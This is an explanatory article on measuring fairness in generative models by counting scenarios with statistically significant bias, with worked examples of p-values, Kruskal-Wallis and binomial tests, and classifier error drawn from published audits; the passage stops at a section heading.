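# Counting scenarios with statistically significant bias as a measure of fairness in generative models

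## What the measure is and the statistics behind it

The share of significant scenarios summarizes how widely a generative model's output differs between demographic groups. A generative model, such as a chatbot, produces text, images or choices in response to a prompt. To audit one for fairness, researchers write a set of scenarios, each a fixed question or prompt. They run each scenario many times, either varying the demographic group of the person in it or letting the model fill in the group. They then test each scenario for a difference between the groups and report the percentage in which the difference is statistically significant.

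Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, give a typical example. They had three language models rank résumés by similarity to job descriptions in nine occupations, and tested each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation for a preference between male and female names. Fourteen tests showed a significant preference for male names, three showed one for female names and ten showed no significant difference, so 17 of the 27 tests, or 63%, showed significant bias. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, report the same kind of percentage for seven image-reading models in 91 scenarios.

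### The formula and a worked case

Suppose an audit has N scenarios. The test in scenario number i yields a p-value, p_i, which is small when chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The auditor fixes a threshold, alpha, usually 0.05 or 0.01. Then

share of significant scenarios = (1/N) × (number of scenarios i with p_i < alpha)

Each scenario scores one or zero, and the share is the average of those scores. With N scenarios, the share can therefore change only in steps of 1/N, which readers can use to check published figures. With 27 tests, each step is 3.7 percentage points. Wilson and Caliskan's gender figures fit these steps, but their race figures do not. They report that Black names won 8.6% of tests and that 6.3% showed no significant difference, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tests out of 27.

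The formula can be worked by hand for an invented example with five scenarios. In each scenario, an auditor asks a model whether an employer should interview an applicant for a different job. The auditor submits the same application 100 times under a man's name and 100 times under a woman's, and counts the "yes" answers.

| Job | "Yes" for the man | "Yes" for the woman | p-value | Below 0.05? | Below 0.01? |
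|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60 | 40 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| Accountant | 55 | 45 | 0.16 | no | no |
| Designer | 52 | 50 | 0.78 | no | no |
| Sales manager | 57 | 43 | 0.048 | yes | no |
| Nurse | 30 | 48 | 0.009 | yes | yes |

The p-values come from a standard test for two proportions. For the engineer, 50% of the answers across both names are "yes". If both names had that underlying rate, the gap between two batches of 100 answers would have a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.071. The observed gap of 0.20 is 2.83 times that. If the rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would have a probability of about 0.005.

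At a threshold of 0.05, the auditor flags three of the five scenarios and reports 60%. At 0.01, the sales manager scenario is no longer significant, so the figure falls to 40%. The nurse scenario, where the bias favors the woman, counts the same as the engineer scenario, where it favors the man.

### What "bias" means here

Audits of this kind often use "bias" to mean only a difference, rather than a fault as in ordinary speech. In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) define bias in a language model as "demographic difference", meaning that the output, or the probability the model assigns to a text, changes with the identity mentioned in the input. They state that some of these differences will be benign and others harmful, and they leave it to the people who use a model to decide which are which for their own task.

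The researchers' examples show how mixed the category is. When a user mentioned being an autistic dad, the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 replied that it was sorry to hear that, the kind of misplaced pity the researchers wanted to catch. When another user mentioned being a left-handed grandma, the chatbot claimed to be one too, which is odd but not obviously harmful. The researchers also concede that sympathy may be the right response to someone who is unemployed or going through a divorce.

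Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, called their results "gendered correlations" rather than "bias" because they regarded bias and fairness as subjective and specific to a culture. Similarly, the claim that a model "is biased in 60% of scenarios" is better read as meaning that in 60% of scenarios the output differed between groups by a statistically significant amount at the chosen threshold.

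### Null hypothesis, p-value, threshold, effect size, power

A null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test checks against the data. In the invented audit, it is that the model answers "yes" equally often for both names. Choosing a different null hypothesis can change the verdict. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) compares profiles of people written by four models with real-world proportions. Given only a name as a cue, GPT-4o-mini described 99.8% of 500 men and all of 500 women as politically liberal. These results give almost no evidence against the null hypothesis that the model treats men and women alike, but both figures are highly significant if the null hypothesis is that its profiles match the real distribution of political views.

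The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the engineer example it is 0.005, which means that a model with no preference would produce a gap of 20 points or more in about five of every thousand repetitions of the experiment. Because the calculation assumes that the model is fair, the p-value is not the probability that the model is fair, though people often read it that way.

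A scenario is flagged when its p-value falls below a chosen threshold, which also sets the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, a model that treats the groups exactly alike will still be flagged in about one scenario in twenty, and at 0.01 in about one in a hundred.

Effect size is how large the difference is, whatever the number of samples. Percentage points are the simplest unit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a résumé audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026)

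 reports its results this way. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, said "yes" to white-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black-coded ones, a significant gap. For the much newer GPT-5.4-mini the gap was 0.14 points in the other direction and not significant. The first gap rests on roughly 24,000 pairs of otherwise matched applications: in 953 of them only the white-coded name got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-coded name did.

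Another common unit is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) report it alongside p-values in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They took 60 correct student answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, rewrote each with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, and had two models grade all the versions out of ten. That makes nine conditions per model, with 20 answers in each. Qwen 2.5 took an average of 0.30 points off essays with grammar errors, with a p-value of 0.010. Llama 3.3 took slightly more, 0.35 points, off informal answers in mathematics, but the p-value was 0.26. Llama's deductions varied far more from answer to answer, so their average is weaker evidence of bias. Cohen's d reflects this, at 0.64 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama.

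These two models also rank differently by the share of conditions with a significant penalty than by the size of the penalty. Qwen's penalty was significant at the 0.05 level in four of nine conditions and Llama's in three, but Llama's average penalty was larger, at 0.47 points against 0.35. Jadhav and colleagues describe Qwen's bias as more pervasive and Llama's as more severe.

Power is the probability that a test flags a real difference of a given size. Suppose the model's true rate of "yes" answers in the invented audit is 55% for accountants with a man's name and 45% for those with a woman's. With 100 answers per name, the test has only about a 30% chance of flagging that gap at the 0.05 threshold. With 400 answers per name, the chance is about 80%.

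With too few pairs of scores, a test has no power to detect bias. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pressed seven models to score a patient's pain from a transcript that held no information about it, and then swapped the patient's race. They compared the paired scores with a signed-rank test. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which occurs when all five differences point the same way. At least six pairs are needed to get below 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 0.031. Only four of the seven models yielded enough pairs, between 18 and 46 each, and none showed a significant difference between the White and Black personas.

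A scenario that isn't flagged may therefore still involve unequal treatment. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) wrote in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for a general audience, that the models selected men's and women's names "at equal rates" in 37% of cases. Those cases are the ten tests out of 27 in which the difference was not statistically significant, but the rates may still have differed.

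### Where the measure comes from

Researchers have scored language models by counting statistically significant results since at least 2020, when Webster and colleagues introduced a metric called DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations". They wrote sentences with two gaps, such as one about a person who studied some subject at college. They filled the first gap with a male or female name, had the model fill the second, and kept its top three suggestions. For each suggested word, they used a chi-square test of the null hypothesis that the model offers the word equally often for both genders. DisCo is the number of words for which the test rejects this hypothesis, averaged over the sentences. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that it has no clear upper limit.

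Smith and colleagues turned the count into a fraction two years later. Their dataset, HolisticBias, has 594 terms for describing people, such as "Deaf", "Catholic" or "working-class", grouped into 13 demographic axes, including ability, religion and nationality. Combining the terms with various nouns in 26 sentence templates produces about 460,000 sentences.

Smith and colleagues computed the perplexity of these sentences under two of their models, GPT-2 and BlenderBot 2.0. Perplexity is higher when a text is less probable under the model. For every pair of descriptors within an axis, they compared the two sets of perplexities with a Mann-Whitney U test, which pools the numbers, ranks them, and checks whether one set tends to rank above the other. The null hypothesis is that a sentence with one descriptor is as likely to have the higher perplexity as a sentence with the other. They called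 the fraction of pairs for which they rejected this hypothesis the "Likelihood Bias" of the axis. They counted pairs of descriptors rather than scenarios, but the arithmetic is the same.

For the template "I love [plural noun phrase]", GPT-2's Likelihood Bias ranged from 38% for nationality to 78% for "characteristics", a mixed axis that includes military service, parenthood, immigration and job status. BlenderBot 2.0, which like GPT-2 is now of historical interest only, ranged from 54% for nationality to 82% for sexual orientation.

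HolisticBias also contains eight nonsense words, including "blicket" and "tulver", as a baseline for how models handle unfamiliar terms. Smith and colleagues ran a similar test on a third model, RoBERTa, and found significant differences in 25% of the nonsense pairs with one template and 57% with another. Eight words make 28 pairs, so those figures correspond to 7 and 16 pairs. The measure detected real differences in how the model handles these words, but the differences harm no group because the words don't describe people.

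### Why evaluators use it

Webster and colleagues say they wanted "a digestible number for comparison". An audit with dozens of scenarios and several models produces hundreds of results, and few readers will work through them. One percentage per model fits in an abstract and lets readers rank the models at a glance.

The measure also works for outputs that have no common unit, such as perplexities, grades out of ten, suggested words and places on a shortlist. An evaluator cannot average these together but can apply a suitable test to each, and every test returns a p-value between zero and one. The evaluator can therefore add a new kind of scenario to an audit without inventing a common scale.

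Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so almost any scenario will show some gap between groups. A significance test looks like a principled way to discard gaps that are only noise. Webster and colleagues checked this for DisCo by assigning names and terms to random groups instead of genders. The score fell to 0.0 or 0.1, compared with 3.1 to 3.7 for names grouped by gender on the first four models they compared. This is good evidence that their metric was responding to gender. However, they had applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty of the random comparisons would also have counted as significant.

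## How scenarios are built and answers become scores

Gulati and colleagues wanted to know whether multimodal models, which take both images and text as input, judge people by their looks. Psychologists have long studied this habit in humans as the "attractiveness halo effect", in which people credit good-looking strangers with unrelated virtues such as honesty or intelligence. To test a model for this effect, the researchers needed pictures that differed in attractiveness and little else.

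### Faces, questions and prompts

The researchers took 462 photos of faces from two collections made for psychology experiments. The Chicago Face Database supplied 300, with 25 for each gender in each of six racial groups. The FACES database supplied the other 162, with 27 for each gender in each of three age groups. Everyone in the photos has a neutral expression and sits in front of a plain background, and the gender, race and age labels are self-reported. The researchers put every photo through a beauty filter from a popular selfie app and kept both versions, for a total of 924 images.

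*When beauty filters reality* (Royal Society, 2024), the study behind this set of faces, had already tested the filter with human raters. At least 25 people rated each image without knowing about the filter. They found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with it and none less attractive, and it had no significant effect on the gender or race they perceived. The filter also made people look younger, so part of any gap between the two versions could be a reaction to age.

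Each scenario is a question about the person in the picture, with two possible answers marked (a) and (b). One question is whether the person is confident or insecure. The prompt tells the model to make its best estimate and respond only with one of the letters. There are 91 questions: 39 about jobs, 41 about traits and 11 about conditions such as being rich or poor.

Language models often favor an option because of its position in the prompt. The researchers therefore asked every question in four forms, swapping the two answers, the letters in the closing instruction, both, or neither. They ran each form with three random seeds, which fix the randomness in a model's output. This makes 91 × 924 × 4 × 3 = 1,009,008 prompts per model, and 7,063,056 for all seven models.

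All seven were open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Qwen2 and LLaVA 1.5. Newer models have since replaced them. Gulati and colleagues left out models that run on a company's servers, such as GPT-4, because the photo collections' licenses forbid sending the faces there.

### From twelve answers to one score

In every scenario, the researchers labeled one of the two answers the stereotyped choice. For doctor and nurse it is "doctor", the job stereotypically linked to men, and for confident and insecure it is "confident", the positive trait. An answer scores 1 if it matches the stereotyped choice and 0 if it doesn't. Each face gets twelve answers per scenario, and their average is the order-invariant score:

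order-invariant score = (number of stereotyped choices) / (4 orders × 3 seeds)

Here is an invented set of twelve answers for one face.

| Form of the question | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Confident" first, letters in order | confident | confident | confident |
| "Confident" first, letters swapped | confident | confident | insecure |
| "Insecure" first, letters in order | confident | insecure | insecure |
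| "Insecure" first, letters swapped | insecure | confident | insecure |

Seven of the twelve answers are "confident", so the score is 7/12, or 0.58. The model chose "confident" five times out of six when it came first and twice out of six when it came second. Averaging over the two orders cancels this preference for the first option. A model that always answered (a), whatever the face, would score 0.5, and so would a model that chose each word equally often.

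For each scenario and model, combining answers in this way turns 11,088 answers into 924 scores, one per image. A statistical test then compares the 462 scores for the original faces with the 462 for the filtered ones. Gemma's average score for "confident", for instance, was 0.39 without the filter and 0.69 with it.

Labeling one answer "stereotyped" rather than the other affects only the direction of a difference between groups, not the share of significant scenarios. Swapping the labels would turn every 0.58 into 0.42, but the gap between the groups would stay the same size and so would the p-value. This matters because the label is loose in places. Among the conditions, the stereotyped choices include "rich", "immigrant" and "religious", which hardly belong to one stereotype.

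How answers that fit neither option are treated can matter more. Suppose a model answers "confident" six times, "insecure" twice and refuses four times. Gulati and colleagues' formula scores every answer except the stereotyped choice as 0, so the result is 6/12, or 0.5, the same as if the model had answered "insecure" each time it refused. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) use the same four orders and three seeds but drop answers they can't parse, which gives 6/8, or 0.75. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) score the two options +1 and −1 and a refusal 0, which gives 4/12, or 0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1.

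If a model refuses equally often for both groups, these rules will usually give the same group the higher score. If it refuses more often for one group, scoring refusals as 0 on the first scale can produce a significant difference even when the model's actual choices are the same for both. Excluding refusals avoids this problem but hides the difference in refusal rates.

### Choosing the scenarios

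Most of the 19 job pairs with a gender stereotype, such as pilot and flight attendant, come from Fraser and Kiritchenko, who used 2022 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to match mostly male occupations with mostly female ones. Gulati and colleagues used the bureau's figures to create 12 pairs with a racial stereotype, such as construction worker and aircraft pilot. They listed occupations in which Asian, Black, Latino or White workers were strongly represented and drew pairs at random, making sure every combination of two groups appeared.

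No dataset existed for jobs that depend on looks, so the researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of jobs. Three of the researchers then refined these to eight pairs, including influencer and factory worker.

The traits came from word lists that other researchers had used to study stereotypes. Gulati and colleagues wanted the words from one list of 374 that were "most likely to exhibit an attractiveness bias". They made a cluster of words such as "beautiful" and another of words such as "ugly", picked the six words closest to each cluster, and had GPT-4 supply the opposites. They used a related method on a second list. *ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) supplied a few more pairs, including art lover and bookworm. The 11 conditions also came from existing collections of visual stereotypes.

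Choosing words this way itself raises the share of significant scenarios. Suppose a model reacts measurably to looks in 100 of 400 possible pairs of trait words. An auditor who draws 40 pairs at random will get about ten of the sensitive ones and report a share of about 25%. If another auditor picks 40 pairs for their closeness to "beautiful" and "ugly", and 30 of them are sensitive, that auditor will report 75% for the same model.

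Results from Kolli and colleagues suggest that this problem arises in practice. They generated 500 synthetic faces, changed one visual feature at a time, such as glasses or a business suit, and asked six models 25 two-option questions. The changes strongly shifted answers about whether the person was stylish (by an average of 0.244 toward the favorable answer) or wealthy (0.114), but barely affected answers about whether the person was honest, loyal or trustworthy. The category of the question explained more of the variation in these shifts than the category of the visual change did (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.248 against 0.153). An auditor could therefore change the overall result substantially by adding or removing questions about style and money.

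Repetition has a similar effect. Gulati and colleagues' trait list includes both "calm or agitated" and "calm or raging", both "loving or cold" and "loving or hateful", and both "neat or sloppy" and "neat freak or slob". The twelve racial job pairs use only ten occupations. Each pair counts as a full scenario, so a model that links beauty with neatness can be flagged twice for nearly the same association.

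Picking likely cases is a sensible way to find out whether a halo effect exists at all, but a poor way to estimate how much of a model's behavior it affects, because the 91 scenarios aren't a sample from any defined set of questions. They also include the eight jobs that GPT-4 helped to write, where Gulati and colleagues regard good looks as a real advantage or even a requirement. A significant difference on one of these jobs adds as much to the share of biased scenarios as a significant difference on honesty. The researchers used the same 91 scenarios to measure gender, age and race bias, so a higher share for attractiveness than for race may partly reflect which words they chose to test.

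### Putting the group in the prompt or leaving it open

Gulati and colleagues chose the faces, so they knew each person's group before the model answered and could compare the answers directly. It is hard to make inputs that differ only by group. A photo with and without a filter shows the same person, but comparing men with women means comparing different people, who may differ in many ways besides gender.

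Fraser and Kiritchenko dealt with this by using Midjourney, an image generator, to draw 50 scenes four times each, with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. One scene shows a person in hospital scrubs, and the question is whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. The backgrounds still differed slightly between versions. Kolli and colleagues' edits keep the same face throughout, but changing the clothes required full-body portraits instead of head-and-shoulders ones, so the framing changed too.

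An auditor can also leave the group out of the prompt and count who appears in the output. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave three image generators 100 prompts on the same pattern, such as a request for a photo of one real person who is a lawyer. They collected 20 images per prompt from each generator, or 6,000 in total. In 31.7% of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator, every usable image showed a man.

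This design is closer to how people use image generators, but the auditor has to choose a reference ratio, such as the proportion of women among lawyers that would be fair. Lyu and colleagues used 50:50 rather than the make-up of the real workforce.

Jiang and colleagues used both designs in one study. They showed models two faces side by side and asked where the nurse was, for example. They also showed pictures without people, such as a messy room, and asked whether the owner was male or female. They left occupations out of this second test because a picture of a firefighter, for example, usually shows the person's gender.

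A list of gendered words is often enough to count the groups in text output. To count them in images, auditors first have to label the people shown. Few can do that by hand for thousands of images, so most use a classifier, a second model that labels gender or race.

### When the classifier is wrong

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) measured how far a classifier can distort the count. Crowdworkers labeled about 9,000 faces from the image generator StyleGAN2, and 64.2% of the faces were women. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% put the figure at 61.0%. Another, with an accuracy of 86%, put it at 53.2%, which looks close to parity.

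The better classifier recognizes 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, so it mislabels 1.7% of men as women. If p is the true share of women, then on average

measured share = p × 0.947 + (1 − p) × 0.017

With p at 0.642, this comes to 0.614, close to the 0.610 that Teo and colleagues observed. The classifier loses more women than it gains from mislabeled men. The two kinds of error cancel only if women make up about 24% of the images. Teo and colleagues' correction, which they call CLEAM, solves the equation for p:

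corrected share = (measured share − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017)

The correction changes a measured share of 0.610 to 0.638, which is much closer to the true share. It also matters for research on fairer generators. Teo and colleagues list three published improvements in fairness, of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, which are all smaller than the 4.98% relative error of their best classifier on the same attribute.

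In an audit that counts significant scenarios, such errors can both hide real bias and produce false findings of bias. Suppose a scenario has 400 images and the auditor tests the share of women against 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A true share of 64.2% is 5.7 standard errors from 50% and would be flagged. The weaker classifier's estimate of 53.2% is 1.3 standard errors away, with a p-value of about 0.2, so the scenario would not be flagged.

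An auditor can flag a generator as biased even if it draws exactly as many women as men. The weaker classifier correctly labels 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, so it would label about 44.1% of this generator's images as women. That is 2.4 standard errors below parity, with a p-value of about 0.02, which is significant at a threshold of 0.05. Collecting more images makes this false flag more likely, because it reduces the standard error but not the classifier's error.

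Lyu and colleagues found further problems when they compared seven gender detectors with their own hand labels. For each prompt, they divided the gap between the numbers of men and women by the total, then averaged the results across prompts. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 1 means only one gender per prompt. Using the hand labels, the generator Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 scored 0.631, the lowest of the three generators. The detector CLIP-Prob gave it 0.801, which is 27% too high and moved it from least biased to second most biased.

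CLIP-Prob labeled gender correctly 98.2% of the time. However, it discards every image for which its confidence is below 90%, which removed about four fifths of the images that human labelers found clear. That left three or four of the 20 images per prompt. Small batches rarely split evenly, so even a balanced generator would score 0.375 on average with four images per prompt, compared with 0.18 with 20. This probably accounts for some of the overstatement.

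About one image in eight showed nobody, several people or no visible face. The human labelers set these images aside, but the basic version of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, assigned a gender to all of them.

All seven detectors were more accurate for men than for women. The commercial service Face++ was right for 98.1% of men and 77.1% of women, a gap that doesn't show up in its overall accuracy of 91.6%. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested gender classifiers on 13,200 generated faces and found that they make more mistakes on less attractive faces, especially those of non-White women. If so, the error rate may differ between prompts for a fashion model and prompts for a cleaner. A correction like CLEAM, which assumes one error rate per gender, would then overcorrect some scenarios and undercorrect others.

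### The ban on neutral answers

Gulati and colleagues avoid classifier error, but their design has a different weakness. A photo doesn't show whether someone is honest or owns a home, so the accurate answer to most of the 91 questions is that nobody can tell, and the prompt doesn't allow that answer. They excluded neutral answers deliberately, because these would add noise and complicate the measurement. With only two options, every scenario yields a score on the same scale from 0 to 1, and a single test works for all of them.

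Fraser and Kiritchenko also told models to choose only one option, but they treated a refusal as a legitimate result. In their view, an unbiased model can respond to an ambiguous picture by declining to choose, by choosing at random, or by relying on some cue other than race or gender, such as an expensive suit, as long as it then gives the same answers for all four versions of the person. Refusal rates for the four models they tested ranged from zero to 40%, with the highest from miniGPT-4 on questions about the social status of white people.

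A forced choice turns refusals into guesses, which can exaggerate a slight leaning. The size of the effect depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less likely answers. Suppose that for one face a model gives "confident" a probability of 60% and "insecure" 40%. At a temperature of 0.2, the value Kolli and colleagues used, it will answer "confident" about 88% of the time, and at zero it always will. If the probabilities are reversed for another face, the model will answer "confident" only about 12% of the time at 0.2, and never at zero. A 20-point difference between the faces in the model's probabilities thus becomes a 77-point difference in its answers, or 100 points at a temperature of zero. A low temperature therefore makes a weak preference much easier to flag, though it doesn't create one where there is none.

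Gulati and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody built these models for forced-choice tests. They argue that the models are general-purpose products and that users will ask them such questions and expect answers, so any bias will appear whether or not the format was intended. This is convincing for software that must rank or sort people, since it has to produce an answer for everyone, but less so for a chatbot that can decline. Gulati and colleagues note that GPT-4's safeguards often kept it from responding to a picture of a single face, in which case the user sees no biased answer.

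Fraser and Kiritchenko's figures offer some support for the forced choice, at least on the older models they tested. Refusal rates were similar across groups. On status, for example, miniGPT-4 declined for 40% of the white subjects and 38% of the Black ones. The four models also chose most of the time, and all four linked men to the mostly male occupations significantly more often than women, even though they could refuse.

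## The test in each scenario and the choice of threshold

The share of significant scenarios depends on the test the auditor uses to compute a p-value from each scenario's scores, and on the significance threshold.

### How the Kruskal-Wallis test works

To compare filtered with unfiltered faces, Gulati and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test. Like the Mann-Whitney test, it pools the scores from all groups and ranks them from lowest to highest. Equal scores share the average of their ranks. If the groups don't differ, high and low ranks should mix evenly across them. The statistic H grows as the mix becomes less even. *5.6 Kruskal–Wallis Test*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the formula:

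H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × (sum of T²/n over the groups) − 3(N + 1)

Here N is the total number of scores, n is the number in a group and T is the sum of that group's ranks.

Suppose a model calls five unfiltered faces "confident" 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 times out of twelve, and five filtered faces 5, 7, 9, 10 and 11 times. The two fives share rank 3.5. The unfiltered faces have ranks 1, 2, 3.5, 5 and 7, which add up to 18.5, and the filtered faces have the remaining 36.5. Then

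H = 12/110 × (18.5²/5 + 36.5²/5) − 33 = 3.53

The auditor corrects for ties by dividing H by C = 1 − (sum of t³ − t) / (N³ − N), where t is the number of scores in each set of ties. One tied pair among ten scores barely changes H, which rises to 3.56. The real data contain many more ties, because 924 faces share only 13 possible scores, from 0/12 to 12/12.

If the groups don't differ, H approximately follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution, whose shape depends on the number of groups. The p-value is the share of that curve lying beyond the observed H. These are the values H must exceed:

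| Groups compared | p below 0.05 | p below 0.01 | p below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (filter or gender) | 3.84 | 6.63 | 10.83 |
| Three (age) | 5.99 | 9.21 | 13.82 |
| Six (race) | 11.07 | 15.09 | 20.52 |

The invented example has a test statistic of 3.56 and a p-value of about 0.06, so it narrowly avoids being flagged. Its ten scores are also about the fewest for which the approximation is reliable. The documentation for *kruskal*, a function in the Python library SciPy, recommends at least five scores per group.

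The test suits order-invariant scores because it doesn't require them to follow a bell curve, and many cluster near 0 or 1. It also works for any number of groups, but with more than two, a significant H doesn't show which groups differ. Gulati and colleagues ran the test in two ways on their 12 job pairs with a racial stereotype, using a threshold of 0.01 both times. When they compared all six racial groups, 70.2% of the results were significant. When they compared only the two groups that the stereotype concerns, such as Latino and Black faces for cleaner and security guard, 35.7% were. The six-group test also detects differences unrelated to the stereotype, and it uses 600 images rather than 200.

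### Moving the threshold

Thirty-three of the 91 scenarios pair a positive trait with a negative one. Gulati and colleagues published H for every model in each of these, so anyone can recount the significant scenarios at another threshold. The counts below are out of 33 and include differences in either direction.

| Model | p below 0.001 | p below 0.01 | p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 30 | 31 | 31 |
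| Phi3.5 | 28 | 28 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Molmo | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Qwen2 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Pixtral | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| All seven | 90.5% | 92.6% | 94.8% |

At the study's threshold of 0.01, Gemma has 31 flagged scenarios (94%) and Phi3.5 has 28 (85%). Raising the threshold to 0.05 adds three for Phi3.5, which are calm or agitated (H = 4.01), focused or cheating (H = 4.01) and peaceful or controversial (H = 4.88). It adds none for Gemma, though Gemma's H for calm or raging is 3.82, just below the cut-off. Both models then have 31, which moves Phi3.5 from the lowest share of the seven models to a tie with three others.

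The preprint seems to mix results from two thresholds. Its abstract reports a halo effect in 94.8% of the relevant scenarios, but its results section reports 92.6%. The first figure is the share of results significant at 0.05 (219 of 231), and the second is the share at 0.01 (214 of 231). The abstract probably kept figures from an earlier draft that used the looser threshold, which might also explain why it reports an attractiveness bias in 86.2% of all scenarios while the results section reports 83.8%.

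Changing the threshold hardly affects the overall share of significant results for these trait pairs, because most values of H are far above any usual cut-off, often in the hundreds. It has a larger effect for racial stereotypes about jobs, where 18 of the 84 results from the two-group test (21%) are significant at 0.001, 30 (36%) at 0.01 and 38 (45%) at 0.05. It also changes the order of the models. Gemma has four flagged job pairs at both 0.01 and 0.05, while Qwen2 goes from two to five.

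The effect of the threshold depends on how many results lie near the cut-offs. Only 10 of the 231 trait results have an H between 3.84 and 10.83, compared with 20 of the 84 racial ones. A looser threshold detects more real differences but also produces more false positives. Both 0.05 and 0.01 are conventions, unrelated to how much unequal treatment is acceptable. If the share of significant results depends heavily on the threshold, it is weak evidence for ranking models, even before any correction for the number of tests.

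### The same person twice

The Kruskal-Wallis test is for independent samples. For repeated measurements of the same subjects, SciPy's documentation refers readers to the Friedman test. Gulati and colleagues' test treats the filtered and unfiltered photos of the same 462 people as 924 unrelated faces.

The Kruskal-Wallis test can miss a consistent effect. Suppose ten people get 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 "confident" answers without the filter, and each gets one more with it. The test gives an H of 0.52 and a p-value of 0.47, because the differences between people are much larger than the shift. A test of each person's change does find a significant effect. If the filter had no effect, a rise and a fall would be equally likely, and the probability of ten changes in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.002. The study's figure of 83.8% therefore probably leaves out some small but consistent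 reactions to the filter.

For gender, age and race, the test instead overstates significance, because the researchers pooled both versions of each photo and so counted every person twice within the same group. If the two versions always got the same score, H would be about twice as large as it would be with each person counted once. Gemma's result for cleaner and security guard has an H of 6.73, which only just passes at 0.01. Half of that, about 3.4, wouldn't pass even at 0.05. The filter changes many scores, so the actual inflation is less than double, but it matters most for the racial results, where many values lie near the cut-off.

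Another weakness appears when nearly every face gets the same score. Suppose all the faces tie except for k of them, which have the same lower score and all belong to one version. The formula then simplifies to

H = 923k / (924 − k)

Four such faces give an H of 4.01, which is the value for Phi3.5 in two of the three scenarios that became significant at 0.05. Phi3.5's average score in both scenarios is 1.00, with and without the filter. The two results therefore appear to depend on four faces out of 924. One different answer out of twelve would have been enough for each of these faces, because the test uses ranks and ignores the size of the differences between scores.

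The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation here. It gives a p-value of 0.045, but if four odd faces were split between the two versions at random, all four would be in the same version about 12% of the time. By that exact calculation, neither scenario is significant at 0.05, so Phi3.5 gains one scenario instead of three and ends up with 29, compared with Gemma's 31.

### Counting men and women: the binomial test

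When the model fills in the group itself, as an image generator does, there may be only one set of images. The auditor counts the women and compares their share with a reference ratio. Hammad and Sowah (2025) did this for DALL-E 3, Emu, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*. They report generating 50 images per model for each of 30 prompts, nearly all of them professions. They labeled the images by hand and tested each batch against a 50:50 ratio.

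Their test was the exact binomial test. If each image independently shows a woman with probability r, the probability of exactly k women in n images is

P(k) = C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. The p-value adds up the probabilities of every count that is no more likely than the observed one. No approximation is involved, so the test is valid for small batches, though with only 50 images it will often miss a moderate skew. At a reference of 50:50, a batch with 32 images of one gender has a p-value of 0.065, and a batch with 33 has one of 0.033. The auditor therefore flags a batch of 50 from 33 upward at a threshold of 0.05, and from 35 upward at 0.01.

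Hammad and Sowah's table has 119 p-values, of which 110, or 92%, are below 0.05. The 120th cell is blank because Stable Cascade generated pictures of buildings for "an Architect". At a threshold of 0.01, the count falls only to 106, since most batches were extremely lopsided. For example, Stable Cascade and Stable Diffusion XL generated only men for a CEO.

The four models showed statistically significant bias in similar shares of scenarios, with 27 of 30 for DALL-E 3 and Emu, 28 of 30 for Stable Diffusion XL and 28 of 29 for Stable Cascade. Yet DALL-E 3 mostly generated women, including 78% of its CEOs. OpenAI's software was rewriting the prompts before the model received them, and one rewrite turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic.

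However, the published p-values don't fit batches of 50. The value 0.484, which occurs twice, is what the test gives for 46 images out of 100, whereas 23 out of 50 would give 0.67. The researchers may have entered percentages where the test requires counts. If every batch contained 50 images, between five and seven of the 110 flagged cells would no longer be significant, and the share would fall to 87% or 88%. The overall finding would still hold, but readers could not detect the discrepancy from the headline percentage alone.

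### Half and half, or the real workforce

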